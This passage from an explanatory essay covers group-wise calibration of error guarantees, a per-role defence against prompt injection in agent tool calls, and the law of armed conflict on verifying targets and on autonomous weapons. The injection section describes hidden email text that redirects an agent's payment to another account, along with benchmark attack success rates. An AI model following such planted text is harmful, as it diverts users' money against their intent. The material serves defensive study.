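Vellore and Jha tried calibrating each class separately. On BoolQ, this greatly improved coverage for the "false" questions, though coverage stayed somewhat too low when the permitted error rate was small. On CoLA, it raised coverage above the target for RoBERTa-base, a larger model. In theory, calibrating by class should reach the target in every class. Vellore and Jha note that no method they tried did so when the data were not exchangeable.

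Each group needs its own calibration data, with at least 9 cases for a limit of 10 percent and 99 for a limit of 1 percent. With fewer cases, diagnostic software has to include the condition in every list.

Each attribute that the designers add multiplies the number of groups. Seven skin conditions, two sexes and six skin types make 84 combinations, so 500 calibration images would give about 6 per combination. Mehrtens and colleagues point out that calibration images may be hard to gather for rare conditions. They also mention a debate about whether a clinic with enough images should instead use them to train a better model.

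People also belong to several groups at once, as a 22-year-old woman with a family history of heart disease does. For overlapping groups, Barber and colleagues calculate a threshold for each sufficiently large group that contains the case and use the most cautious one. Kaur and colleagues note that this can be highly conservative. They describe a later method, which Gibbs and colleagues proposed in 2023, that also gives exact guarantees for overlapping groups.

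A natural group for each patient is their neighbourhood, meaning the people with the most similar records. Whether this helps depends on how many numbers a record contains. Barber and colleagues show that with n labelled cases and at least 2n + 1 numbers per record, a guarantee that must hold for all exchangeable data is as hard to provide for all large neighbourhoods as for all large groups of any kind. With 999 labelled cases, the threshold is 1,999 numbers. A single phone screenshot has more than a million pixels, so designers would have to summarise it drastically before similarity could help.

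Kaur and colleagues group cases by how the model behaves on them. They found that ordinary conformal prediction fails most often when the model assigns high confidence to a wrong answer. Since the software can't identify which answers are wrong, they use a *trust score* as a substitute. This score is the distance from the new image to the nearest training image outside the predicted class, divided by the distance to the nearest training image in the predicted class. A low score suggests that the model has picked the wrong class.

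Kaur and colleagues then let the threshold depend on the model's confidence and the trust score. This generally reduced the differences in coverage on four large image collections. It also improved coverage across skin types on a set of clinical skin images, without using any information about skin type.

Repeated observations of the same case can also help. In *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, Lee, Barber and Willett (2023) study cases that come in clusters, such as pupils from the same classroom. Pupils in one classroom tend to resemble each other, as do the steps in one agent run, so the pupils in a study are not exchangeable in the ordinary sense. They restore the marginal guarantee by giving each classroom equal weight, however many pupils it contributes.

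If the data include several outcomes for exactly the same features, a method can estimate how outcomes vary for one kind of case. Lee and colleagues use this to control the average of the squared error rate, which is higher when failures are concentrated in a few kinds of case. If every kind of case has an error rate of 10 percent, the average square is 0.01. If one kind in ten always fails and the others never do, the plain average is still 10 percent, but the average square is 0.1.

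In their simulations, this kept error rates low for all values of the features but made the ranges wider, especially when the model fitted the data badly. Most decisions about people happen once and have a single outcome, unlike a blood test, which researchers can repeat on the same patient.

### Limits for each role in an agent's tool calls

Agents operate other software through *tool calls*, which are commands with named fields, such as the recipient, body and attachments of an email. Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, argue that designers should set separate limits for different kinds of field. In their example, a user asks an agent to pay an invoice, and hidden text in an email redirects the payment to another account. Outside text may legitimately influence the body of an email, but it should never determine where money goes.

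Rahman and colleagues call a field "violated" when untrusted text changes its value against the user's intention. Suppose recipient fields are 5 percent of all fields, and the designers allow violations in 1 percent of fields overall. Out of 10,000 fields, 500 name a recipient and 100 may be violated. If all 100 violations are in recipient fields, 20 percent of recipient fields are violated.

The highest failure rate a role could have is the overall limit divided by that role's share of the fields. In the data that Rahman and colleagues used, about 12 percent of the fields were what they call target fields, which determine where an action goes. An overall limit of 1 percent would therefore allow violations in up to about 8 percent of target fields.

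To guarantee a rate of 1 percent among the recipient fields with an overall limit, the designers would have to set that limit at 0.01 × 0.05, or 0.05 percent, which is the same product a × d as before. Rahman and colleagues call it the "price of coarseness" and prove that a system that learns only the average loss of each call can't avoid it. Such a system may be unable to distinguish a set of calls with all its violations in recipient fields from one with all its violations in message text.

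The paper's method sorts fields into roles, such as target, credential, command and content, and calibrates a threshold for each role. To score a field, it compares the field's similarity to the untrusted text with its similarity to the user's request. If the score is above the threshold, the system restores a trusted value if it has one, and abstains or refers the matter to someone else if it doesn't.

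Rahman and colleagues tested the method by replaying recordings of six language models under attack. In AgentDojo, a benchmark with banking, travel and office tasks, an overall limit of 10 percent allowed violations in 10.5 percent of GPT-4o's target fields. In InjecAgent, another benchmark, the same limit kept violations to 2.9 percent of all fields, but every attack on a target field succeeded. With a separate threshold for each role, no target field had a violation in either case.

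This protection came at a considerable cost in completed tasks:

| | No defence | One overall threshold | A threshold for each role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 39.7% | 6.0% | 0% |
| Tasks completed if the system rejects suspicious calls | 35.1% | 27.4% | 9.9% |
| Tasks completed if it restores trusted values | 35.1% | 35.0% | 25.2% |
| Harmless fields blocked or changed | 0% | 16.4% | 30.6% |

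These estimates come from recordings, so they don't show whether an agent would have found another way to finish a task after being blocked. Most of the protection seems to come from separating the roles. When Rahman and colleagues kept the thresholds fixed and changed the model or the attack, separate thresholds stayed within the limit just as reliably without the conformal correction as with it.

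A limit for one role still applies to an average within that role. The rate for recipient fields covers all of them, including those that no attacker has tried to change. This made little difference in the benchmarks, where attackers had tried to change 85 to 94 percent of the target fields. But if attackers in real use tried to change only one recipient field in a thousand, a guard that stopped none of these attacks would have a violation rate of at most 0.1 percent, well under a limit of 1 percent. Rahman and colleagues therefore also describe calibration on attacked fields alone, which limits the share of attacks that succeed, however common attacks are.

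### Where refinement stops

Dividing the cases into smaller groups leaves less data for each group. In the study of tool calls, each calibration set contained between 0 and 22 credential fields, such as passwords, too few to support a limit of 1 percent. Rahman and colleagues pooled credentials with targets and commands and could then guarantee 1 percent for the pool. But that limit applies only to the pool's average, so it could again hide failures among the credentials. All six models together produced only about 91 credential fields, enough to support a limit of about 3 percent with 95 percent confidence. A limit of 1 percent would require about 300.

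Some groups have no calibration cases. Designers often use most examples of a rare class in training. Octadion and colleagues report that the median class has three examples left in Pl@ntNet-300K, a collection of plant photographs, and two in iNaturalist-2018, a broader wildlife collection. They state that no procedure can guarantee coverage for a class with none left. For such a class, some existing methods return every possible class, while others use the shared threshold, which may suit the rare class badly.

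Octadion and colleagues estimate a threshold for a class without calibration examples from how the trained classifier represents it, particularly how close it lies to other classes. They tested this method on ImageNet by deleting the calibration examples of 300 classes. Coverage in the worst of these classes rose by 5.8 percentage points, which was 42 percent of the improvement that a method with access to the test answers could achieve. This improvement was measured, and no theorem guarantees it for a new class. It also came partly at the expense of other classes, because they kept the average length of the lists fixed. In one trial, 11 percent of classes gained coverage and 43 percent lost a little.

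They also found that with fewer than about 35 test examples per class, nobody could have demonstrated an improvement in the worst class, even by using the test answers. In the plant collection, 83 percent of classes had fewer than 30 test examples, and in iNaturalist-2018, 97 percent did. For most of these rare classes, there is no reliable way to tell whether the system performs well or badly.

Even with unlimited data, someone would have to choose which group of cases to average over. Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. Suppose an agent proposes to pay a new plumber late at night on behalf of a 70-year-old user. The agent's failure rate might be 0.2 percent for all payments, 0.5 percent for users over 65, 3 percent for payments to new accounts, and 6 percent for payments to new accounts at night. All four figures can be correct, and this payment belongs to all four groups.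 An operator can therefore quote 0.2 percent to reassure a user who could cite 6 percent as a reason to be asked before the agent pays.

Narrower groups contain fewer past cases, so their rates are less certain. The narrowest possible group contains only this payment, which leaves no past cases from which to estimate a rate. The designers also can't try several groupings on the calibration data and keep the one with the best figures. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* points out that the guarantee for separate groups assumes the groups were chosen independently of that data.

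Designers may not have calibrated a guarantee for the group of cases that matters most to a user. Mehrtens and colleagues consider software that can answer "benign", "malignant" or both. With a coverage target of 90 percent, it could answer "both" for 90 percent of patients and give a single, wrong answer for the rest. The guarantee would hold even though every definite answer was wrong, and a doctor would be most likely to act on those answers.

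The right grouping depends on which differences between cases ought to count, and that depends partly on what is at stake. Rahman and colleagues separated recipients from message text because a wrong recipient does more damage. A clinic might separate melanoma from moles for a similar reason. This leaves open whether people have a moral claim not to be judged by group figures at all. But suppose the agent is about to pay a new account at night. An operator who relies on the overall rate for all payments has decided that neither the new account nor the hour matters. If the operator owes the user an assessment of this payment, the operator needs to justify that decision, and the overall rate can't justify it.

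## What the law of armed conflict requires before each attack

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, turns distinction, proportionality and precautions in attack into specific duties for attackers. An operator who owes a phone user an assessment of one payment has no comparable treaty spelling out what the assessment must contain. Because the Protocol lists attackers' duties, we can ask what an error rate could contribute to each.

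### The treaty rules

The United Nations publishes the full text. These provisions matter most here:

| Article | Rule |
|---|---|
| 51(5)(b) | An attack is indiscriminate, and so unlawful, if the civilian harm it "may be expected to cause" would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". |
| 52(2) | Attackers may strike only military objectives. An object is one if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. |
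| 57(2)(a)(i) | Those who plan or decide upon an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the targets are military objectives and that the Protocol does not prohibit attacking them. |
| 57(2)(a)(ii) | They must take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods, so as to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. |
| 57(2)(a)(iii) | They must not decide to launch an attack if they can expect it to cause excessive civilian harm. |
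| 57(2)(b) | The attacker must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one, that it has special protection, or that the civilian harm would be excessive. |
| 57(3) | If several targets offer a similar military advantage, the attacker must choose the one whose attack is likely to endanger civilians least. |

Meeting one duty does not excuse an attacker from the others. Suppose planners have verified that a building is an ammunition depot, and the expected harm to its neighbours is not excessive. They must still use a smaller bomb if they have one that would destroy it, or wait until the workshop next door has closed if waiting is feasible. Under Article 51, the enemy's misconduct does not cancel these duties, so an army whose opponent hides among civilians must still take the precautions in Article 57.

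### Who owes the duties, and when

By June 2025, 175 states had ratified the Protocol, according to the encyclopedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey have not signed. These states still have similar duties under customary law, which develops from practices that states follow and accept as binding.

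The duties under Additional Protocol I and customary law may not match exactly. At a round table of the International Institute of Humanitarian Law (IIHL, 2021), an Israeli military speaker, giving a personal view, accepted that custom requires certain precautions but noted disagreement about their exact scope and wording. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, report that the United States generally accepts the Protocol's targeting rules as custom, but not Article 57(3).

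Within an army, the duties in Article 57(2)(a) fall on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". When states negotiated the Protocol, Switzerland and Austria argued that only senior commanders could realistically meet them. Sari writes that most states now reject this limit. Britain's manual applies the duties to everyone from commanders-in-chief to "single soldiers opening fire on their own initiative", as long as the person has some discretion over how to carry out the attack. An outline in the ICRC's *Precautions in attack* lists the duty to cancel an attack as a separate, general duty. A pilot who sees a school bus pull up beside the target must therefore break off the attack, even if someone else planned it.

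Planners must verify the target, and the duty continues until the attack begins. The British manual gives the example of an enemy headquarters that stops being a military objective once the unit has moved elsewhere, so armies have to keep reviewing their target lists. According to the Danish and Norwegian manuals, putting a person or building on an approved list does not fulfill the duty. If Norwegian forces lose sight of a person they plan to attack, they must identify that person again. A weapon that picks its own targets complicates the timing of verification, because nobody has a particular target to verify at launch.

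### The four parts of verification

Sari divides verification into four tasks. Suppose an army believes that a warehouse on the edge of a town holds rockets.

1. **Gathering information.** The planners collect evidence about the warehouse and its surroundings, such as drone footage and intercepted calls. A 1973 commentary by the ICRC on the draft treaty treated a complete lack of information about a military objective as a bar to attack.
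2. **Assessing reliability.** They ask how old the evidence is, whether the enemy could have planted it, and whether two reports that agree both came from the same informant. Denmark's manual calls for several types of information, preferably independent of each other.
3. **Legal characterization.** They decide whether the facts make the warehouse a military objective. Warehouses are normally civilian, so the answer depends on how the enemy is using this one or intends to use it, and on whether destroying it now would give a definite advantage.
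4. **Individuation.** Someone confirms that the building about to be hit is the one the planners verified, and not the identical one next door.

NATO spreads these tasks over several stages. Officials validate a target from a file, sometimes weeks before the strike, and the attacking force makes a "positive identification" of the actual object just before firing. Sari argues that the duty is fulfilled only at this last stage, because the earlier work concerned the target as the file described it. Following the procedure may still not fulfil the duty. Sari cites the researcher Merel Ekelhof, who observed that a single intelligence source can sometimes satisfy the formal test for positive identification without showing that the object is a lawful target.

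An error rate is most directly relevant to reliability. If the planners used image-recognition software to find the warehouse, its error rate in tests helps them decide how much weight to give its output. If the software matches the building in view to stored images, the error rate can also help them judge whether it is the building they intend to attack. But it can't supply missing information about this warehouse or establish whether destroying it would bring a definite military advantage today.

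### Evidence that each target needs its own check

The treaty's wording supports Sari's view that the duty concerns the specific target. Planners must verify "the objectives to be attacked" and check that the Protocol does not prohibit attacking "them". The ICRC's 1973 commentary described identification as required "in a given case". Article 51(4) also prohibits attacks that are not directed at "a specific military objective".

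National manuals contain similar rules. Under the American manual, attackers are to confirm that the person or object is the intended target. Norway's requires planners to locate "the right person", and Denmark's extends verification to anything that could help clarify the nature of the individual or object.

Sari also relies on court judgments. Dragomir Milošević commanded the Bosnian Serb corps that besieged Sarajevo. In his appeal at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), the judges rejected the argument that the character of a zone could justify attacks there. They held that an attacker must distinguish civilians from combatants case by case, and they looked at the status of the people targeted in specific incidents. In the trial of Pavle Strugar over the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town, the judges required more than an assertion that enemy forces might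 have been inside the walls. They looked for credible intelligence about the specific target and found none.

These prosecutions were for attacking civilians and civilian property, not for failing to verify targets, so they support Sari's reading only indirectly. The wording of the treaty and the manuals is stronger evidence. Still, the argument about zones in the Milošević case resembles relying on an average. If nine in ten people in a district are fighters, an attacker who treats everyone there as a fighter is wrong about one person in ten. The appeal judges did not ask whether such an error rate was low enough.

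### Effort and results

Verification is an obligation of conduct, and the treaty requires as much effort as is feasible. Many states define "feasible" as practicable or practically possible, taking into account all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. Under New Zealand's manual, commanders are to consider what reconnaissance they have available, how complete and reliable their information already is, and how much danger their forces would face in gathering more.

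The same level of effort can therefore be enough for one attacker and too little for another. A patrol under fire may have to rely on a glimpse through binoculars. A headquarters with a drone overhead and an hour to spare has to use both, unless it needs them for something more urgent. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia concluded that commanders must set up an effective intelligence-gathering system and direct their forces to use available technical means to identify targets during operations.

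An attacker who fires at a building on a hunch breaches the duty to verify the target, even if the building turns out to be full of rockets. A unit could therefore breach this duty in every attack and still have an excellent record of hitting military objectives.

The record is still relevant to feasibility because it can affect what a commander must do in the next attack. If tests show that one of two available sensors misidentifies far fewer vehicles than the other, a commander who picks the worse one needs a good reason.

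### How sure an attacker must be

The Protocol deals with doubt in two places. Article 50(1) requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. Article 52(3) sets a similar presumption for objects that normally have a civilian purpose, such as houses and schools. Neither says how much doubt is too much. Sari collects a range of answers:

| Source | What it asks of the attacker |
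|---|---|
| ICRC commentary on the Protocol | Seek more information even if there is only slight doubt |
| France and Spain | Reasonable certainty that the target is lawful |
| Norway | The target is more likely than not to be lawful |
| United Kingdom | Give the benefit of the doubt only if the doubt is substantial |
| United States | An honest belief in good faith, based on more than speculation |

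Only Norway's standard is easy to express as a number (above 50 percent). Critics widely reject the ICRC commentary's standard as unrealistic, because intelligence in war is rarely complete. Britain's standard is also not entirely fixed, because its manual adds that the rule on doubt does not override a commander's duty to protect the troops or preserve the military situation.

Armies sometimes set stricter standards as policy. In 2013, for counterterrorism strikes outside areas of active hostilities, the United States required "near certainty" about the target and near certainty that the strike would not injure or kill non-combatants. Schmitt and Schauss note that such policies do not show what the law requires.

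Schmitt and Schauss argue that no fixed threshold fits the law. In their view, the more valuable the target, the more uncertainty the law tolerates. They write this as

V<sub>DE</sub> × P<sub>DE</sub> > V<sub>UH</sub> × P<sub>UH</sub>.

V<sub>DE</sub> is the value of the effect the attacker wants, and P<sub>DE</sub> is the probability of achieving it. V<sub>UH</sub> is the value placed on the harm if the target turns out to be a civilian or a civilian object, and P<sub>UH</sub> is the probability of that harm. Each probability has several parts. To achieve the effect, the attacker must have identified the target correctly, the weapon must work, and the death or damage must lead to the result the attacker wants. For example, killing an insurgent leader may achieve little if a capable deputy takes over the next day.

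In a simple case, the weapon is certain to kill whoever is there, and killing the right person is certain to have the desired effect. If p is the probability that the attacker has identified the person correctly, the condition becomes

p × V<sub>DE</sub> > (1 − p) × V<sub>UH</sub>.

If the two values are equal, p must be above 50 percent. For a low-ranking fighter whose death is worth a quarter as much as the harm from a mistake, p must be above 80 percent. For a commander whose death is worth four times as much as that harm, p only has to be above 20 percent. Taken literally, the formula would allow an attack on someone who is almost four times as likely to be a civilian as to be the commander.

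That result is hard to reconcile with the presumption in Article 50(1), and Norway's standard would forbid the attack. Schmitt and Schauss partly guard against it by saying that the evidence must always go beyond speculation, and that nobody should apply the formula mechanically, since a commander can't put exact figures on any of its terms. But evidence beyond speculation can still leave a person more likely than not to be a civilian, so that requirement alone doesn't rule out the attack.

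They also describe two other sliding scales. The law professor Geoffrey Corn proposes different standards of proof for different kinds of target, with the lowest for enemy soldiers and equipment in a conventional war. In such a war, he would accept artillery fire at a target nobody has seen, such as an enemy gun located by radar. Adil Haque, also a law professor, requires at least reasonable belief and raises the standard steeply as the target's military value falls. He argues that mistakenly killing an innocent person is morally worse than mistakenly sparing a dangerous one who may go on to kill.

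All three approaches depend on how likely a mistake is, so a measured error rate can be useful evidence. But the probability that the attacker is wrong about this target also depends on the mix of targets and other objects present. Suppose software recognises 99 percent of rocket launchers and mistakes 1 percent of lorries for launchers. In an area with 10 launchers and 1,000 lorries, it will flag about 10 of each, so roughly half the flagged vehicles are lorries. In a column of 10 launchers and 10 lorries, about 99 percent of the flagged vehicles are launchers. The attacker therefore needs to know something about the traffic on this road to judge from the test results how much doubt remains.

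### Weighing harm against advantage

Once attackers know what they are about to hit, they can compare the civilian harm they expect with the military advantage they anticipate. A court judges both by what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available at the time, so it would not excuse an attacker who expected excessive harm just because that harm did not occur.

Only death, injury and damage to civilian objects count as harm. Inconvenience does not count unless it leads to one of these, as it might if an attack cut off heating in midwinter. Schmitt and Schauss follow the experts behind a Harvard manual on air and missile warfare in defining "excessive" as a significant imbalance between harm and advantage.

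Experts disagree on how to count harm that is possible but uncertain. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a family of five is at home beside the target. The possible answers include these:

- Schmitt and Schauss multiply each possible harm by its probability, which gives 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 deaths.
- Most of the experts who wrote the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a restatement of the law on cyber operations, rejected such discounting. The attacker either reasonably expects the family to be there and counts all five, or regards the possibility as speculative and counts none.
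- The Harvard experts counted harm only if it was more likely than not, which here also gives none.

Schmitt and Schauss defend weighting each possible civilian death by its probability, because counting an unlikely death in full would restrict attackers too much and ignoring it would disregard a real danger to civilians. The sum of these weighted deaths is an expected value in the mathematical sense, but it describes one attack, with its own weapon, distances and pattern of civilian life. Averages from weapons tests and earlier strikes can help estimate the probabilities, much as they do in the software that armies use to predict damage around a target.

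The military advantage also depends on the chance of hitting the target. Prosecutors at the ICTY once argued that a target's value cannot justify an attack if the shells have almost no chance of hitting it and are certain to hit civilian objects. If the chance of a hit is 5 percent, the attacker can't weigh the civilian deaths against the military advantage as if a hit were certain.

### Why numerical cut-offs are disputed

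Civilian lives and military gains have no common unit, and some of the delegates who negotiated the Protocol objected to comparing them for that reason. They also feared that attackers could always claim an advantage large enough to justify the harm. A numerical limit seems to avoid these problems, and some armies have used one.

*Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) examines the *non-combatant casualty cut-off value*, the number of expected civilian deaths below which an officer may approve a strike without asking a higher level of command. The United States and its allies used such values in their campaign against the Islamic State group. Dorsey also quotes an operator who told +972 Magazine that the Israeli military could bomb anyone who had recently worn a Hamas uniform, and kill 20 civilians in the strike, "even without special permission".

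Dorsey objects that proportionality requires a fresh judgment in each case, whereas a casualty cut-off applies the same limit to many cases. Officers may come to treat any strike below the cut-off as lawful and approve it without much thought. AI systems that estimate casualties could make this worse, because they produce many figures quickly and commanders may be less likely to question a precise figure. Dorsey accepts that such systems can sometimes help protect civilians, but argues that a formula can't replace legal and moral judgment.

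A simple example supports the legal part of this objection. With a cut-off of five expected civilian deaths, an officer could approve destroying a lorry full of tents in a strike likely to kill three civilians, even though the harm would almost certainly be excessive. A strike that would kill eight civilians but stop a major assault on a city would need higher approval, even though it might be lawful. The number of deaths alone can't show whether an attack is proportionate, because proportionality also depends on the expected military advantage.

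Cut-offs are not necessarily unlawful. An army can use a cut-off only to decide who must approve a strike, as long as the officer who approves strikes below it still weighs civilian harm against military advantage. A very low cut-off can also protect civilians if the army treats it as an additional restriction. Dorsey's objection is strongest when an officer approves a strike because it falls below the cut-off.

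### The 200-metre standard in Gotovina

The best-known judicial dispute over a numerical standard concerned distinction. In August 1995, Croatian forces shelled Knin and other towns held by Croatian Serbs. When the ICTY tried the Croatian generals Ante Gotovina and Mladen Markač, its judges had to decide whether the gunners had aimed at military targets or at the towns themselves.

Three witnesses disagreed about how accurate the artillery was. According to Quimbee's *Prosecutor v. Ante Gotovina & Ivan Markač*, a case summary for law students, the trial judges settled on a margin of error of 200 metres and treated shells that landed farther than that from any military target as fired indiscriminately at civilians. They convicted both men based on this finding and other evidence, including artillery reports and evidence about the aims of the operation.

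In a filing published by the ICTY, the defence called the 200-metre standard arbitrary. It argued that the prosecution had not made the figure part of its case, so the defence had no chance to challenge it at trial, and that the judges had failed to rule out other reasons why shells might land more than 200 metres from a target.

The generals won their appeal in ICTY's *Prosecutor v. Ante Gotovina and Mladen Markač* (2012). IWPR, a news organisation that covered the tribunal, reported that the appeal judges called the distance test the "cornerstone and organising principle" of the trial judges' analysis of the shelling. But the appeal judges found that the trial judgment did not show that any evidence supported a 200-metre margin, or explain specifically how the trial judges had arrived at it. *The International Criminal Tribunal for the Former Yugoslavia* (2013) notes that the trial judges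 had been unanimous and the appeal judges were divided. The majority on appeal acquitted both men on all counts.

These criticisms concern the lack of evidence for the figure, so they don't rule out statistical evidence about accuracy. Suppose tests had shown that 2 percent of shells aimed at a barracks land more than 200 metres away. If gunners fired 1,000 shells at barracks, about 20 would land that far away, and none of those 20 would by itself prove that anyone had aimed at civilians. If 300 landed that far away, the judges would have good evidence that many of the shells had been aimed elsewhere or that the guns were much less accurate than in the tests, but they still wouldn't know which shells, if any, had been aimed elsewhere.

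### One strike or the attack as a whole

An average needs a set of cases, and the proportionality rule is the one place where the law may let an attacker consider several strikes together. States disagree about whether the military advantage in that rule is the advantage from each strike or from the attack as a whole.

Two bridges that carry supplies to the same front illustrate the case for judging strikes together. Destroying one gains almost nothing because the enemy can use the other, but destroying both cuts the supply line. If planners had to judge each strike in isolation, almost any civilian harm at either bridge would be excessive, even though the combined operation might be clearly worthwhile.

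Schmitt and Schauss quote several states that take this wider view. When they ratified the Protocol, Australia and New Zealand declared that an attacker must expect the attack to make a "relevant and proportional contribution" to the overall military objective. The American manual requires an expected contribution to the advantage from the attack as a whole. Canada's manual refers to the success of the overall operation.

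The words "concrete and direct" limit what military advantage an attacker can count. The ICRC's commentary takes them to mean that the advantage should be substantial and relatively close, and excludes gains that would appear only in the long term. The British manual rules out a "pious hope" that an attack might eventually improve the military situation. An attacker therefore can't justify a strike simply by saying it helps win the war.

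The wider view also gives only limited support to averaging, because on the Australian and New Zealand wording, each attack needs to make a proportional contribution of its own. Suppose one strike destroys a headquarters without harming any civilians, and another, in the same operation, kills 30 civilians to destroy a single lorry. Unless destroying the lorry did something important for the operation, the success at the headquarters can't make up for the 30 deaths, even if they might not look excessive when weighed against both targets together. The two bridges are different because the value of each strike depends on the other.

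Article 51(5)(a) also prohibits bombarding several clearly separate military objectives as one when they are in a town or a similar concentration of civilians. For example, an army can't draw a circle around three barracks in a town and treat everything inside, including the streets between them, as a single target.

The dispute also concerns only military advantage, and therefore proportionality. Even if an attacker may count the two bridges as one operation, it must still verify both targets, take feasible precautions at both, and call off the strike on either if a bus carrying passengers appears and the harm would now be excessive.

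A population-level guarantee averages over cases that are much less closely related. The vehicles in a weapon's calibration set may come from test ranges or earlier battles, and hitting one did not make hitting the next more valuable. Even under the broadest of these national readings, these cases are not parts of one attack.

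## Whether test results can discharge an attacker's duties in advance

A commander who launches an autonomous weapon has to judge the attack before the weapon has found a target. Test results are among the few pieces of evidence available then. An imaginary drone in Trumbull's article for the Lieber Institute illustrates how much they can support that judgment. The drone circles over an area until it detects an enemy armoured vehicle, then dives into it and explodes. In testing, it identified armoured vehicles with 99 percent accuracy but mistook one in ten school buses for armoured vehicles.

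Suppose a commander sends enough of these drones to examine each vehicle in an area once. The area could be a desert front with 100 armoured vehicles and 1 school bus, or a contested town with 10 armoured vehicles and 50 school buses.

| Expected result | Desert front | Town |
|---|---|---|
| Armoured vehicles struck | 99 | 9.9 |
| School buses struck | 0.1 | 5 |
| Share of strikes that hit a bus | 0.1% | 34% |
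| Errors of either kind, per vehicle examined | 1.1% | 8.5% |

The drone and its test results are the same in both places. If each bus carries 30 children, the expected number of children on the buses the drone hits is 3 at the front and 150 in the town. An army could prove that the drone errs on at most 2 percent of vehicles in places like the desert front, but that proof would not help a commander in the town.

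The test results are also uncertain. Trumbull doesn't say how many buses were in his imaginary tests. If the drone mistook 10 out of 100, the true rate could plausibly be from 5 to 18 percent, so the commander in the town should expect the drone to hit about two to nine buses.

### Limits on time, place and munition

Trumbull's two limits, flying only at night and staying at least 500 feet from schools, would make the drone lawful to use without improving its target recognition. They help because the buses are almost certainly empty at night and most of them are parked at schools. If 45 of the town's 50 buses are at schools overnight, the expected number of buses struck falls from 5 to 0.5. In a city, the operator can also choose a smaller munition, so that a correct strike on an armoured vehicle harms fewer people nearby.

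All of this depends on facts that the tests did not measure, such as where the schools are and when the buses run. The limits on time and place change what the drone will encounter, but operators can impose them only if the manufacturer has built in the necessary settings and the army has trained people to use them.

Each limit also helps with a different duty. Flying at night greatly reduces the expected deaths, which matters for proportionality. But an empty school bus is still a civilian object, and an attacker must do everything feasible to avoid targeting it. With five buses left in its path, the drone still has a 41 percent chance of hitting at least one, assuming its errors are independent. Trumbull wants the operator to be confident that the drone will not strike civilian objects. An operator in this town would need to find those five buses or keep the drone away from the streets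 where they might be.

The length of the search also matters. Trumbull also imagines a weapon that searches for tanks over 100 square miles for 24 hours. It might strike a tank in an open field, or the same tank an hour later as it drives through a town. The weapon would be equally accurate in both cases, but the harm to civilians could be very different, and an operator who isn't watching may not know which strike will happen.

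### Whether the attacker can finish the assessment at launch

The ICRC argues that each attack by an autonomous weapon begins when a person activates the weapon. In its view, only humans may decide whether an attack is lawful, and since by definition no human intervenes after activation, they must decide beforehand. It cites as precedent a protocol on landmines, which applies several of the rules on attacks from the moment someone lays the mine.

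Users must therefore ensure that every strike the weapon might make will be lawful, whatever triggers it, throughout the area and for as long as the weapon is active. They must allow for all relevant changes that they can reasonably foresee. In an ICRC example close to Trumbull's, an attack is indiscriminate if someone activates a weapon against a type of military vehicle where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it. This would rule out using the weapon in the town. The desert front is less clear, because a strike on its one bus is possible but has only a one in ten chance of happening.

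Read literally, a duty to ensure that every possible strike is lawful permits no error rate above zero. That would be stricter than the duty to verify in Additional Protocol I, whose negotiators rejected the words "shall ensure" as unrealistic. But the ICRC also writes of a user being "reasonably satisfied" that an attack will not be indiscriminate, which allows a milder reading. On that reading, users must keep narrowing the weapon's task until they can foresee no civilian object that would trigger the weapon.

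For this reason, the ICRC recommends treaty rules that would allow autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, and never people. Armies would have to limit the duration, area and scale of the weapons' use, use them only where there are no civilians or civilian objects, and ensure that a human can intervene. The ICRC notes that armies already use most of these weapons in similar ways.

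The ICRC is more doubtful about statistics for weapons whose behaviour is hard to predict. Drones in a complex swarm may react to one another in ways nobody planned, so users could describe the swarm's performance only with probability distributions for the conditions they expect. The ICRC finds it difficult to accept that a commander could reasonably anticipate the effects of such a weapon, and concludes that it would probably be indiscriminate by nature.

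That objection is weaker against Trumbull's drone, which makes a known kind of mistake. A commander who knows that the drone confuses buses with armoured vehicles can keep it away from buses. A swarm might make fewer mistakes overall, but if those mistakes follow no known pattern, its commander can't plan around them.

Sari thinks, contrary to the ICRC, that attackers cannot complete the duty to verify by the time they activate a weapon. The duty concerns the particular object that the weapon is about to strike, and at activation no such object has been selected. Attackers can gather information and define the class of lawful targets beforehand, but someone or something must still confirm that the object belongs to that class.

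Sari argues that under the ICRC's position, only humans may make the legal assessment and they must assess the particular target, so nobody can ever use an autonomous weapon lawfully. The ICRC and most states reject that conclusion, but Lieblich and Benvenisti accept it. Sari avoids it by allowing machines to carry out parts of the assessment. He reads Article 57 as placing the duty on the people who plan or decide upon an attack, without requiring them to perform every check themselves. A weapon that holds fire when its confidence in a match is too low can apply the rule on doubt. Trumbull disagrees, writing that these obligations apply to humans and cannot be delegated to machines.

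The ICRC could reply that if only enemy armoured vehicles can trigger the drone in a particular stretch of desert, its user knows that whichever vehicle it strikes will be one of them. In the same way, a guard who empties and locks a museum gallery knows that anyone who sets off the alarm is an intruder, without knowing who it will be. But this knowledge depends on excluding everything else. If a bus might drive into the area, the user knows only that the target will probably be an enemy armoured vehicle.

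On Sari's view, the weapon's own examination of a vehicle can complete the duty if it is good enough, and test results are evidence of how good it is. About 99.9 percent of the vehicles the drone decides to strike at the desert front are armoured vehicles, compared with about 66 percent in the town. Both figures would meet Norway's standard, which is that the target is more likely than not to be lawful. The "reasonable certainty" that France and Spain require would be hard to reach in the town, where about one strike in three hits a bus.

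The treaty also requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target. Sari argues that if people could verify it with more confidence than the machine, they must take part, other things being equal. But if the military disadvantage of waiting for them would far outweigh the added protection for civilians, he would let a sufficiently capable machine do all the verification. A low error rate is therefore not enough, because the attacker also has to compare the machine with the human check that was available.

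Proportionality raises the same problem of timing, because attackers can't estimate the harm around a target before they know where it is. Sari describes several ways to deal with this:

- The weapon can send its sensor data to a human, who makes the judgment. This slows the attack.
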